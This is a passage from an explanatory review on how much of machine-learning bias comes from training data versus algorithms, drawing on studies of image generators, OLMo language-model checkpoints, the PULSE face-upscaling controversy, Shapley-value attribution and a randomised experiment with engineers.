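The effects on language models are also mixed. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a comparison in which every compression method made models less fair, and pruning had especially strong effects. Huang and Fayek (2025) found in *Less Is More?* that the choice of pruning method affects how fairly models summarise people's opinions, and that their own method could preserve or even improve fairness. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, generally did not increase stereotyping more for some groups than for others, but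 its effects varied unpredictably between models.

Pruning could make a model more or less fair, depending on what it removes. According to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a compressed model may become fairer by losing misleading cues about a speaker's group, or less fair by losing what it had learned about uncommon speakers.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence a model. The usual method caps the effect of each example on the weights and adds random noise. Suppose 90 common examples each push a weight down by 1 and 10 rare examples each push it up by 9, so the pushes balance. If the method caps every push at 1, the common examples still push down by 90, but the rare ones push up by only 10, so the model shifts towards the common group. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*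 (2025) reduces this problem by preventing the cap from falling too low.

Noise also distorts counts of small groups more than counts of large ones. If a method adds an error of 10 to each count, the count for a group of 1,000 is off by 1%, but the count for a group of 50 is off by 20%. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found this effect in programs that generate artificial records. Under strong privacy protection, programs that modelled each group separately produced worse data for the minority.

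Some of the harm from private training may come from careless tuning. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) describes earlier work suggesting that private training affects groups unequally mainly when developers reuse settings chosen for ordinary training.

Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, found less stereotyping in VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy. They gave models pairs of sentences that differed only in a gendered pronoun and recorded which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. In one test, where 50% is neutral, VaultGemma assigned the stereotypical sentence a higher probability 50.3% of the time, compared with 58.8% and 62.1% for two ordinary models. VaultGemma was not consistently less biased when the models wrote text, and all the models answered questions too poorly for a useful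 comparison. VaultGemma also differs from the other two models in size or model family, so privacy may not explain the whole difference.

### Is bias a data problem?

Several of these experiments changed a model's bias without changing its data. Wang and Russakovsky nearly eliminated one kind of amplification by moving a cut-off, and Iofinova and colleagues saw more amplification when they trained a network on a single attribute. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* concludes that cleaner training data would be valuable but probably not sufficient.

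Those who call bias a data problem can reply that many effects of the model appear only because the data are skewed. Favouring the most likely answer does not distort the proportions when the answers are equally common and the evidence is symmetrical. Bachoc and colleagues found that their networks learned the rare kind of image without delay once it was nearly as common as the others. In *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026), rebalancing a set of coloured digits helped more when the link between digit and colour was stronger.

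This reply is right about many cases, but equal numbers do not remove every effect. Leino and colleagues found skewed predictions even when both answers were equally common, and Subramonian and colleagues found amplification even when groups were the same size. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) addresses models that recognise some kinds of image better than others despite equal numbers of training examples. One could still blame the data, because more of the weak cues pointed to one answer or because one group was harder to predict, but the developer would need to do more than balance the numbers.

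Skewed data are not necessarily faulty. If women are 70% of the people at stoves in both the photographs and the target population, the data are accurate. A program that always answers "woman" gets the proportion wrong only because its cut-off turns a probability of 70% into a definite answer. If it reported the probability instead, it would match both the data and the population. If developers rebalanced the photographs to 50% women, the program would learn a probability of 50%, which would be too low for that population.

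## Language and image models compared with their data and with labour statistics

A classifier's predictions can be compared with the answers recorded for each case in its training data. For image generators and language models, the training data contain no recorded answer to a request such as "a photo of a mechanic", so researchers have to choose which images or sentences in the data to count.

### Matching captions with prompts

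Seshadri and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for pictures of people in 62 occupations, generating 500 pictures for each occupation with each of four prompts. They compared these with 500 training images per occupation whose captions mentioned the job, and used a program to classify the people in both sets as women or men. For each occupation, they calculated

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

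where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. For engineers, with 10% and 25%, this gives 40 − 25 = 15 points. They left out occupations in which the skew changed direction.

The average was 12.57 points, but much of it came from a mismatch between captions and prompts. The prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the captions did, and captions seem to mention it more often when it is unusual for the job. For example, captions stated the gender for 68% of the training images of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics.

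Suppose a collection contains 200 pictures of mechanics, 50 of them women. At these rates, 34 of the women and 45 of the men have captions that state their gender. Of the remaining 121 pictures, 16 show women, or 13%. A model that had learned perfectly which pictures go with the plain word "mechanic" would draw 13% women. Comparing this with the 25% in the whole collection would give 12 percentage points of amplification.

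The same word can also refer to different kinds of people in captions and in prompts. The training captions that mentioned a "president" included the presidents of a local business association and of a cricket board, but the model usually generated a national leader for the prompt "A photo of the face of a president". Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the 500 captions for each occupation whose wording was most similar to the prompts.

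| Training images in the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All sampled captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| The captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| The most similar captions, without gender words | 4.35 |

The reverse approach, using the training captions themselves as prompts, lowered the average to 0.68 points. That figure is misleadingly low, because many of the captions specified which gender to draw. For captions that did not, the average was 2.05 points.

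An image generator learns which pictures go with which captions, so the comparable part of its data consists of the pictures whose captions resemble the prompt:

learning bias = P(woman | prompt, in the output) − P(woman | similar captions, in the data)

The share of women among all the engineers in the collection is still useful for checking whether people who type short prompts see a smaller proportion of women than the collection contains. They do, and retraining the model to fit its captions more closely might not change that. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting the captions to resemble the prompts people type.

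A researcher who can choose a subset of the data could keep choosing until the amplification disappeared. Seshadri and colleagues limited this risk by selecting captions by their wording, not by who was in the pictures, although the program that measured similarity may itself have gender associations. Some amplification remained. With the most closely matched captions, amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" but 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". The comparison also leaves out part of the system, because Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a separate model, CLIP, whose training data are not public.

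Stable Diffusion 1.5 has been compared with both its training data and the US workforce. Gupta and Brown found that its share of women was on average 27.1 points below that of the US workforce. Seshadri and colleagues measured 3.59 points of amplification relative to the training data when they used the most similar captions without gender words. Much of the shortage of women may therefore have already been present in the comparable training images. This is uncertain because the two papers used different occupations, prompts and measures. Seshadri and colleagues also excluded the occupations that switched from mostly women to mostly men, where the shortage may be largest.

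### Web text and the first OLMo model

*How far can bias go?*, by Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, compares the first OLMo language model with its training text, Dolma, and with US labour statistics. Only 28 of the 220 occupations studied appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and for most occupations women's share was lower in Dolma than in the US workforce.

The tests covered the base model, trained only on ordinary text, and two later versions. One was fine-tuned on instructions and model answers, and the other was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows the change in women's share compared with Dolma, in percentage points.

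| Version | All occupations | Construction | Computing and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −8.5 | −7.3 | −5.7 |
| After fine-tuning | +10.5 | +4.9 | +18.5 |
| After preference training | +27.1 | +10.0 | +46.6 |

Dolma has too few women compared with the workforce, and the base model's output has even fewer. Post-training added so many women that the final version overrepresented them in most occupations. It added far fewer in construction than in computing, so some of the stereotype about men's jobs remained.

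The Dolma figures share the problem with captions, because they cover any sentence that contains an occupation and a gendered word, whoever the word refers to. "The mechanic phoned his wife" contributes both a male and a female word. The prompts also differed between models. The base model continued phrases such as "On a typical day, the engineer", while the later versions answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is an engineer." The different prompts could therefore explain part of the jump from −8.5 to +10.5. The rise from 10.5 to 27.1 is better evidence that training had an effect, because both later versions received the same prompts.

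### OLMo 3 at four stages

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, by Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, studies the 7-billion-parameter version of the newer OLMo 3 at four checkpoints, or saved copies of the model. The first is the base model, and the others were saved after each of the three stages of post-training.

The prompts asked for a story of at most 300 words about a worker. They gave the worker's occupation and whether they had attended university, and left the model to fill in details such as name and gender. Twenty stories for each combination of 15 occupations, two levels of education, four checkpoints and four randomness settings made 9,600 stories in total.

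A second language model then classified the worker in each story as female, male or neither. Gadhia and colleagues tested this model on another 9,600 stories, whose prompts had stated the worker's gender. It gave the stated gender for 90.5% of them, the opposite gender for 5.5% and no gender for 4.0%. Counting pronouns would have missed the gender in more stories, since 15.9% of them were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns.

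If the wrong labels were equally common for women and men, a set of stories in which 70% of the workers were women would appear to have about 68% women, and a set with 10% would appear to have about 15%. Such errors could not create a female majority, but they could noticeably inflate the share of women among carpenters and mechanics. Errors that were more common at one checkpoint than at another could also distort the comparison between stages.

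The main results are odds ratios. The odds of a female character are the number of female characters divided by the number of male ones, and the odds ratio is a checkpoint's odds divided by the base model's. If the base model produces one woman per man, a checkpoint with an odds ratio of 2 produces two women per man. The last two columns of the table convert the ratios into shares for two hypothetical occupations.

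| Checkpoint | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Women, if 50% in the base model | Women, if 10% in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 70% | 20% |
| After preference training | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 73% | 24% |
| After training on verifiable tasks | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 76% | 26% |

Female characters were clearly more common after post-training as a whole. The contribution of the last two stages is less certain, because their intervals overlap widely with the interval for fine-tuning. The increase at the fine-tuning stage is larger, but the comparison has the same weakness as the study of the first OLMo model, because the base model received a differently worded prompt.

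Outside the most male-dominated occupations, the model overrepresented women relative to the US labour statistics for 2025, and the gap grew at each stage. Gadhia and colleagues chose the 15 occupations partly by how the base model treated them, which could have exaggerated the lean towards women, but the base model also leaned female for nearly all of the 84 occupations on their longer list. They use the labour statistics as a reference point and say that models need not match them.

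The choice of occupation made much more difference than the stage of training. Compared with an artist, the odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. Post-training raised the number of women but did not remove this order of occupations. The odds of a female character fell at higher temperatures, the setting that controls randomness. At low temperatures, a model picks its most likely words more consistently, so some of the lean towards women may come from the same tendency to choose likely answers that makes a classifier exaggerate a majority.

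A model could match the gender shares of the workforce in every occupation and still write more repetitive stories about women. When the prompts stated the gender, post-training made the content of stories about men more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after fine-tuning and was not significant at the later checkpoints.

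### What the fine-tuning data can and can't explain

Gadhia and colleagues also examined the roughly 2.1 million pairs of instructions and answers used to fine-tune OLMo 3. They counted 2,412,130 female words, such as "she" and "mother", and 2,239,724 male ones, so about 52% of the gendered words were female. The occupations, however, appeared mostly in connection with men.

A model that copied the overall balance of gendered words would make about 52% of its characters women, and one that copied the gender balance in mentions of each occupation would make most of them men. Neither would more than double the odds of a female character. This is good evidence that OLMo 3 did not learn its lean towards women from the average gender balance of its fine-tuning data.

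The almost even overall count doesn't fully rule out the fine-tuning data as a source of the skew towards women. Many of the 2.1 million pairs teach other skills, such as reasoning or calling software functions. If only a few thousand contain stories about invented people, and most of those people are women, the model could learn to write about women even though the overall count is almost even. Those stories would correspond to the captions that resemble the prompts. The count of occupations also used only the users' messages, whereas fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to write the answers.

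Gadhia and colleagues did not count women in the data for the other stages, which were pretraining, preference training and training on verifiable tasks. They therefore measured the difference between the output and the world at all four checkpoints, but had only a partial figure for the data at one of them.

### Learning from pairs of answers

Preference training makes the data harder to use as a reference, because the model does not simply imitate the preferred answers. The method used for both OLMo models, direct preference optimisation, gives each pair the penalty

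−log σ(β(r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ is the logarithm of the factor by which the preferred answer's probability has changed since this stage of training began, and r₀ is the same for the rejected answer. β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty falls when r₁ rises relative to r₀. A feature that is equally common in preferred and rejected answers does little to change the model, however common it is.

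Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words in the pairs of preferred and rejected answers used to train the first OLMo model. Both kinds of answer contained more male words than female ones, but the average imbalance was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Training away from the rejected answers could therefore have increased the number of women in the model's output, even though the preferred answers still contained more male words. Thaler and colleagues consider this explanation likely, but they did not test it by retraining the model on balanced pairs.

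*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that model family, shows that a model can learn something from pairs of better and worse answers that it can't learn by copying the better ones. Fine-tuning an early version on the preferred answers alone lowered its average score on a set of tests from 70.3 to 64.5. Preference training on the same answers, paired with worse ones, raised the score to 72.9. The tests measured skills such as mathematics and programming, so they don't show how the training affected the model's treatment of gender.

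In that experiment, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answers, and a much smaller Qwen3 model wrote the rejected ones. If the larger model happened to write about women more often, the trained model would learn to do so too, although nobody had expressed a preference about gender. The experiment used the reasoning version of OLMo 3, but the developers used a similar method for the version that answers directly, whose fine-tuning data Gadhia and colleagues examined.

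When a model is trained on verifiable tasks, the data offers no obvious figure to compare its output with. The model writes its own attempts and receives a reward for correct ones, so it is not supposed to copy the proportion of women in the task descriptions. For this stage, comparing the model's output before and after training is more informative than comparing it with the data.

Post-training does not always increase the share of women in a model's output. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found only modest changes in how strongly OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 preferred stereotypes, with some preferences becoming stronger and others weaker. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) found that longer training on human preferences tended to make models assign all the probability to the pronouns of one gender. The gender could differ, so the same training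 could produce too many women in one case and too few in another.

### Commercial models with closed data

Outsiders can compare most commercial models only with the real world, not with their training data. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 1.5 million worker profiles generated by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium with US labour statistics for 41 occupations. The providers have since retired some versions of these models.

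The models usually gave almost everyone in an occupation the same gender. In the median occupation, the more common gender's share was 100% for DeepSeek and Mistral and 99% for GPT-4. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender was the opposite of the workforce's, and in 20 of these the model made a mostly male occupation mostly female. Women are 23% of US chefs, but they were between 59% and 100% of the chefs in the four models' profiles. Women were 78% of the engineers in Gemini's profiles, compared with 15% in the workforce.

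van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the similarities between the models come from shared training data, and that Gemini's female engineers reflect efforts to make its output more diverse. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the profiles. The models may have learned from similar web pages, but they may also have gone through similar post-training or responded in the same way to the single prompt that the researchers used, a possibility they acknowledge. The OLMo studies make it especially risky to infer the contents of the web text from a finished model, because in both of them the share of women changed greatly after the model had learned from that text.

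When a model nearly always gives the most likely answer, even the size of a gap is weak evidence of its cause. Women are 46% of US doctors, and three of the four models made most doctors women. If a model always chooses the more likely gender, and the probability it assigns to a female doctor rises from 49% to 51%, the share of women among its doctors jumps from 0% to 100%. A tiny difference in the training text, a small shift from post-training or a change in the prompt could cause that jump.

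Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for stories about people in 106 occupations. Women were at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men were at least 80% in only five. GPT-2 XL, which predates the widespread use of intensive post-training, made 82% of its main characters men, so the researchers concluded that post-training had probably caused the excess of women. But GPT-2 XL is also much older and learned from different text. The OLMo studies are stronger evidence because they compare versions of the same model.

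Without using the training data, Chen and colleagues ranked occupations by the share of men in the models' stories and compared the rankings with labour statistics and with people's ratings of how male each job seems. All ten models matched the order of these stereotypes more closely than the order in the workforce, although they put far more women in the stories than either the ratings or the statistics would suggest.

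The direction of the gap depends on the type of model and the task. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, showed a woman for 11 of the 67 occupations named in the prompts of *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026). In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), four models that can interpret pictures had to guess the gender of people whose appearance did not reveal it. They called hairdressers male 88–97% of the time, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. When most of the same models could describe the pictures freely, they avoided mentioning gender. A finding that AI "overrepresents" or "erases" women is therefore incomplete without both the model and the task.

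An auditor of a closed model can measure how far its answers to particular prompts differ from a particular workforce, and whether the difference has changed since the last version. The auditor could also measure amplification if the company published the share of women in each occupation among the training examples that resemble ordinary prompts, which would not require releasing the data itself. For preference training, the company would need to publish separate shares for the preferred and the rejected answers.

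## Measuring how much is due to the data and how much to the algorithm

In June 2020, someone gave a blurred photograph of Barack Obama to the image program PULSE, which returned a sharp picture of a white man. PULSE takes a tiny picture of a face and searches for a detailed one that would shrink to the same pixels. Many faces would, so the program has to pick one. VentureBeat reported that it also turned Muhammad Ali into a white man and gave Asian women white features.

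The Gradient collected the Twitter argument that followed. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who worked at Facebook, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". PULSE finds its faces with StyleGAN, an image generator trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs, mostly of white people. LeCun predicted that the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on pictures taken in Senegal. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on fairness in AI, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that even with data on the whole American population, the faces would depend on which kind of error the training minimised. LeCun answered that he had never meant that data were the only cause of bias, but maintained that they were the cause in this case.

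Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, tested several explanations for the bias. They changed which region of StyleGAN's possible faces the program searched, and started the search from many random points. Neither change seemed to matter. They concluded that the bias came from StyleGAN, citing a count in which 72.6% of its pictures showed white people. But according to a report in the AI Incident Database, the artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces from the same StyleGAN model and the same blurred photograph by starting his own search from different random points. Even if the bias did come from StyleGAN, that would not show how much was due to the data and how much to the algorithm, because StyleGAN is the product of both.

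Developers often assume that bias comes from the training data. For *Designing Tools for Semi-Automated Detection of Machine Learning Biases* (2020), Law, Du and colleagues interviewed 11 people who train models at one technology company. Nine of them wanted tools that find what in the training data causes a bias, and one said they would look in the data first.

### Changing the data, the algorithm or both

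A more direct test is to retrain the system with different data, with a different algorithm, and with both.

Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, trained a later version of StyleGAN on sets of 12,000 faces, of which 20%, 50% or 80% were Black and the rest white. The generated faces matched the training proportions within the margin of error, which supports LeCun's prediction about Senegal. The researchers also varied truncation, a setting that makes pictures look better by keeping them closer to the average face. About 4% of the faces in FFHQ are Black, and a generator trained on it also produced 4% Black faces without truncation, but 0% with strong truncation. When most of the training faces were Black, truncation instead raised the share of Black faces, so the effect of this setting depends on the data.

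In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021), Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues varied both the data and the algorithm. They trained generators on sets of cat and dog pictures with different proportions of cats, then sharpened blurred pictures with either PULSE or posterior sampling, which picks at random among the possible originals according to how likely each is. The table shows how often each method changed the animal's species when the blurred pictures were 8×8 pixels.

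| Training pictures | Method | Cats turned into dogs | Dogs turned into cats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats | PULSE | 81% | 2% | 79 points |
| 20% cats | Posterior sampling | 56% | 12% | 44 points |
| 50% cats | PULSE | 32% | 36% | 4 points |
| 50% cats | Posterior sampling | 24% | 29% | 5 points |

Balancing the data almost closed the gap, whichever method was used. Changing the method removed nearly half of the gap, but only when the data were unbalanced.

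Counting the cats in the output instead gives a different result. When both the training data and the test pictures contained 20% cats, PULSE's output contained only 5% and posterior sampling's contained 18%. Changing the algorithm alone therefore almost restored the right share of cats, although any given cat was still far more likely than any given dog to come out as the other species.

Jalal and colleagues attribute the shortage of cats in PULSE's output to choosing the likeliest answer, which also makes classifiers exaggerate a majority. Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs and a blurred picture is twice as likely to come from any given cat as from any given dog. The probability that the picture shows a dog is still 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds, so choosing the likeliest answer produces a dog.

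These training pictures had no data bias, because they contained the same share of cats as the test pictures. The shortage of cats in the output was entirely learning bias, but balancing the data removed it. Retraining therefore measures something different from subtracting the share in the data from the share in the output. It measures how much changing the data would help, whether or not the data misrepresent anything.

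### Dividing the gap between two causes

Suppose a face recognition program is 20 percentage points less accurate for one group than for another. Its developers retrain it once with a better dataset, once with a better algorithm, and once with both.

| | Original algorithm | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 20 points | 10 points |
| Better data | 8 points | 6 points |

The two changes together remove 14 points. If the developers change the data first, that removes 12 points, and changing the algorithm removes another 2. If they change the algorithm first, that removes 10 points, and changing the data removes another 4. The data's contribution is therefore either 12 points or 4, depending on the order. On their own, the changes remove 12 and 10 points, which add up to 22. This is 8 more than 14 because 8 of the points can be removed by either change.

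One solution is to average the two orders:

data: (12 + 4) / 2 = 8 points

algorithm: (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 points

This average is the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 game theory paper by Lloyd Shapley. It gives each participant in a joint project a share of the proceeds equal to the average amount they add, taken over every order in which the participants could join.

The average splits the 8 overlapping points equally by convention, and no experiment could show that the data "really" caused 8 points rather than 12. The method also leaves the last 6 points unexplained, which might come from information the program lacks or from flaws that a different dataset or algorithm would have fixed. If a still better dataset had reduced the gap to 2 points with the original algorithm and to 1 with the better one, the method would attribute 13.5 points to the data and 5.5 to the algorithm, even though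 the original program would be the same.

Each figure in the table should also be an average over several training runs. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found that models retrained in the same way varied substantially in how unequally they treated groups. If the gap typically varies by three points between runs, a developer who trains each version once can't tell whether a two-point improvement is real.

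### A formula for every training example

Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2021), in *Who's responsible?*, extended this idea after the argument about PULSE. Their method, Extended Shapley, gives a value to the algorithm and to every single training example. The algorithm's value is

φ(A) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S|)! / (n + 1)!] × [v_A(S) − v_B(S)]

The sum runs over every subset S of the n training examples, each containing |S| examples. v_A(S) is the performance of algorithm A after training on S, and v_B(S) is the performance of a baseline algorithm, B. The factorials weight the subsets as if we picked a size at random from 0 to n and then a random subset of that size. The algorithm's value is therefore its average lead over the baseline across training sets of all sizes. An example's value depends on how much adding it to a subset changes performance, on average.

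Yona and colleagues proved that only one way of assigning values meets five conditions:

- An example that never affects performance gets zero, and so does an algorithm that always performs the same as the baseline.
- If one adds two measures of performance together, the values add up too.
- The values of the algorithm and all the examples add up to A's performance on the full data.
- Two examples with identical effects get the same value.
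- An example and an algorithm with identical effects also get the same value.

These conditions are reasonable, but the method they lead to can give odd answers because it counts performance on small training sets that nobody intends to use. In a test on predicting ovarian cancer, a simple baseline was 71.9% accurate and a more flexible algorithm 69.0% when both had all 1,000 records. The flexible algorithm still got a positive value because it did better than the baseline with fewer records.

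Yona and colleagues then applied the method to a program that labels faces as male or female. They trained it on 1,000 photographs, of which 21% showed women and 5% showed Black people, and tested it on a more balanced collection. Its accuracy was 94% overall but 22.9 percentage points lower for Black women than for white men. The method attributed 22.1 of those points to the algorithm and 0.8 to the photographs. Among the training photographs, those of Black women narrowed the gap the most, while those of men widened it.

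### Why the baseline matters

The figure of 22.1 points depends heavily on the baseline, an imaginary algorithm with equal accuracy for every group, so it does not show that better photographs would have made little difference. A coin toss would work as this baseline, since it is right about half the time for everyone. Yona and colleagues suggest using a constant classifier, but one that always answers "man" would be right about every man and wrong about every woman.

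Because this baseline has no gap on any training set, the formula sets the algorithm's share to the program's own gap averaged across training sets of all sizes, which was 22.1 points. The gap with all 1,000 photographs was 22.9 points, so the formula assigns the remaining 0.8 points to the data. A small share for the data therefore means only that the gap was about as large with fewer photographs. If a collection contained no Black women, the gap might be equally large at every size, and the formula would assign all of it to the algorithm.

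The size of the algorithm's part depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline had a gap of 15 points on every training set, the algorithm's part would fall from 22.1 points to 7.1. If the baseline's gap always equalled the program's, the algorithm's part would be zero. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline treats equality as desirable regardless of accuracy. They expect the algorithm's part to be smaller under a measure that combines equality and accuracy, if narrowing the gap always makes the program less accurate overall.

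The experiment also drew all its subsets from the same 1,000 photographs, so it doesn't show what a more representative collection would have achieved. The program's input was 128 numbers that another network had extracted from each photograph. That network had been trained on more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities, so any flaw in those pictures counts here as a flaw in the algorithm.

### Biased programmers or biased data

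People choose and write the algorithms, so their prejudices or carelessness could also cause bias. In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Roughly 80% were taking a university bootcamp, where the task was a graded assignment, and the others were freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from details on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. The programs made 8.2 million predictions in total.

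The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

| Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|
| Biased sample | None |
| Representative sample | None |
| Biased sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Biased sample | The reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples |

The conference abstract of *Biased Programmers?* calls the biased sample a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at mathematics. Within each group, the researchers also varied the engineers' incentives to predict well.

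Cowgill and colleagues found that most of the bias in the predictions came from the training data. The reminder made the predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance rather than bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it and wrote worse programs than engineers who had received only the reminder.

The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. This counts against the theory that programmers' prejudices explain much of the bias. However, only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference for them. Programs written by different men tended to make similar errors, and averaging the predictions of a man's program with those of a woman's improved accuracy.

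One third of the benefit of better data came through the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to incentives when they had the representative sample. If better data had reduced an error by 9 points, 3 of those points would have come from the extra effort. One could credit those 3 points to the data, because the engineers would not have made the extra effort without the better data, or to the engineers, because they did the work. Better data and more effort reinforced each other here, whereas the two changes in the face recognition example overlapped.

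The experiment is good evidence that a badly skewed sample can matter more than who writes the program. It can't establish a general ratio between the two effects, because the researchers decided how skewed the sample would be. With a milder skew, differences between engineers would have accounted for more of the remaining bias. The experiment also doesn't show how much the reminder would have helped with a representative sample, because no group received both.

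### More records, more details or a different model

A developer may care more about what to do about a gap between groups than about how much of it comes from the data or the algorithm. In 2018, Chen and colleagues proposed a method that splits the gap into bias, variance and noise. The results suggest whether the developer needs a more flexible model, more records or more details about each person.

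To estimate the variance, Chen and colleagues retrain the model on many random samples and see how much its predictions change. To estimate the benefit of more records, they fit a curve to each group's errors:

error = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training records from the group, and α, β and δ are constants. The first term shrinks as n grows, but δ stays the same. Suppose a lender has records on 10,000 men and 100 women, and that α = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.10 for both groups. The error is 11% for men and 20% for women, and collecting 9,900 more records on women would close the gap. But if δ is 0.15 for women, their error starts at 25%, and the extra records reduce it only to 16%.

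Chen and colleagues tried the method on US census records, predicting whether each of 32,561 people earned more than $50,000. The model missed high earners more often among women than among men. This difference shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 records to 10,000, and the curves suggested that unlimited records would reduce it to about 4 percentage points. Men also had a false positive rate about 8 percentage points higher than women's, and the curves suggested that unlimited records would leave this difference roughly unchanged.

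Noise may account for part of what remains. One estimate put the unavoidable error at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. When noise differs between groups, a model can make their expected errors equal only by using more information or by doing worse than the best possible predictor. Chen and colleagues looked for places where more information might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of the women with high incomes but only 15.7% of the men, so they suggested recording the type of management job in more detail.

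Collecting more data seemed to help most in a test on book reviews. A model that predicted ratings from the text had a squared error of 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The results suggested that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate the difference.

Bias and noise are much harder to estimate than variance. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that both are defined by comparison with the best possible predictor, which is usually unavailable. Chen and colleagues offer a partial solution for developers choosing between two models. The noise is the same for both models, so it cancels out when they are compared, and the developer can estimate how the models' biases differ without knowing how much noise there is.

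None of this separates the share due to the data from the share due to the algorithm. More records and more details both improve the data, but variance also depends on the algorithm, because a flexible model varies more between training sets than a simple one does.

### Narrower questions about causes

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly looked for the source of a bias within the data or the training process. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, in language models by swapping the instruction datasets used to fine-tune different models. The biases depended mostly on the pretrained model rather than on the instruction dataset. This suggests that they come mostly from pretraining, but pretraining involves the text, the network design and the training method, and any of these could be responsible. The result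 may not apply to other biases, since the share of women in the OLMo models' answers changed greatly after pretraining.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compared different flaws in the data and found that wrong labels did more harm than too few examples of a group, across several datasets, algorithms and measures of fairness. A developer who attributes much of a gap to "the data" and responds by collecting more data labelled the same way could therefore be wasting effort.

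*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) divides the gap between groups in a model's predictions among the model's inputs. In a test on predicted income, it traced the gap between men and women to marital status, age and weekly working hours. This shows which information the model uses, but not whether the training data cont, for example, a strong link between marital status and income or the model exaggerated a weak one.

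After one flaw in the data is ruled out, a bias may still come from other flaws in the data rather than from the algorithm. *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (2025) tested a program that outlines breast tumours in medical scans and found that its accuracy varied with the patient's age. The difference remained after adjusting for which collection each scan came from, and the paper took this as a sign of "intrinsic bias". But the adjustment removes only average differences between collections. If every collection had few patients of a certain age, or less careful outlines of their tumours, the resulting difference in accuracy would remain after the adjustment.

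### What an outsider can establish

An outsider who can use a system but not retrain it knows only one of the four figures in the face recognition example, the original gap of 20 points, and even that may be misleading. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that comparisons between groups may be invalid if the test data are unrepresentative, unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how people came to be in the data.

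The outsider can also change one input at a time. Cowgill and colleagues gave the engineers' programs pairs of applicants who differed only in gender. If the predictions for a pair differ, the program responds to gender, but the test doesn't show whether this came from accurate data, skewed data or a fault in training.

If the training data are public, an outsider can train a substitute model on them. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* describes a simple model trained on the public COMPAS records. The ratio of the favourable-outcome rate for Black people to the rate for everyone else was 0.48 in the records and 0.38 in the model's predictions, where 1 would mean equal rates. This is evidence that an ordinary algorithm can widen the disparity in these records, but it does not show how the commercial COMPAS program behaves.

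Some systems let users change part of the algorithm, such as a cut-off, the truncation setting or the way PULSE searches for a face. If changing a cut-off reduced the gap from 20 points to 10, the outsider would have a second figure from the table. This result would disprove any claim by the developer that only better data could narrow the gap. The outsider still couldn't calculate the algorithm's Shapley value, because it also depends on the results with better data.

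## What testing across subgroups shows about each kind of bias

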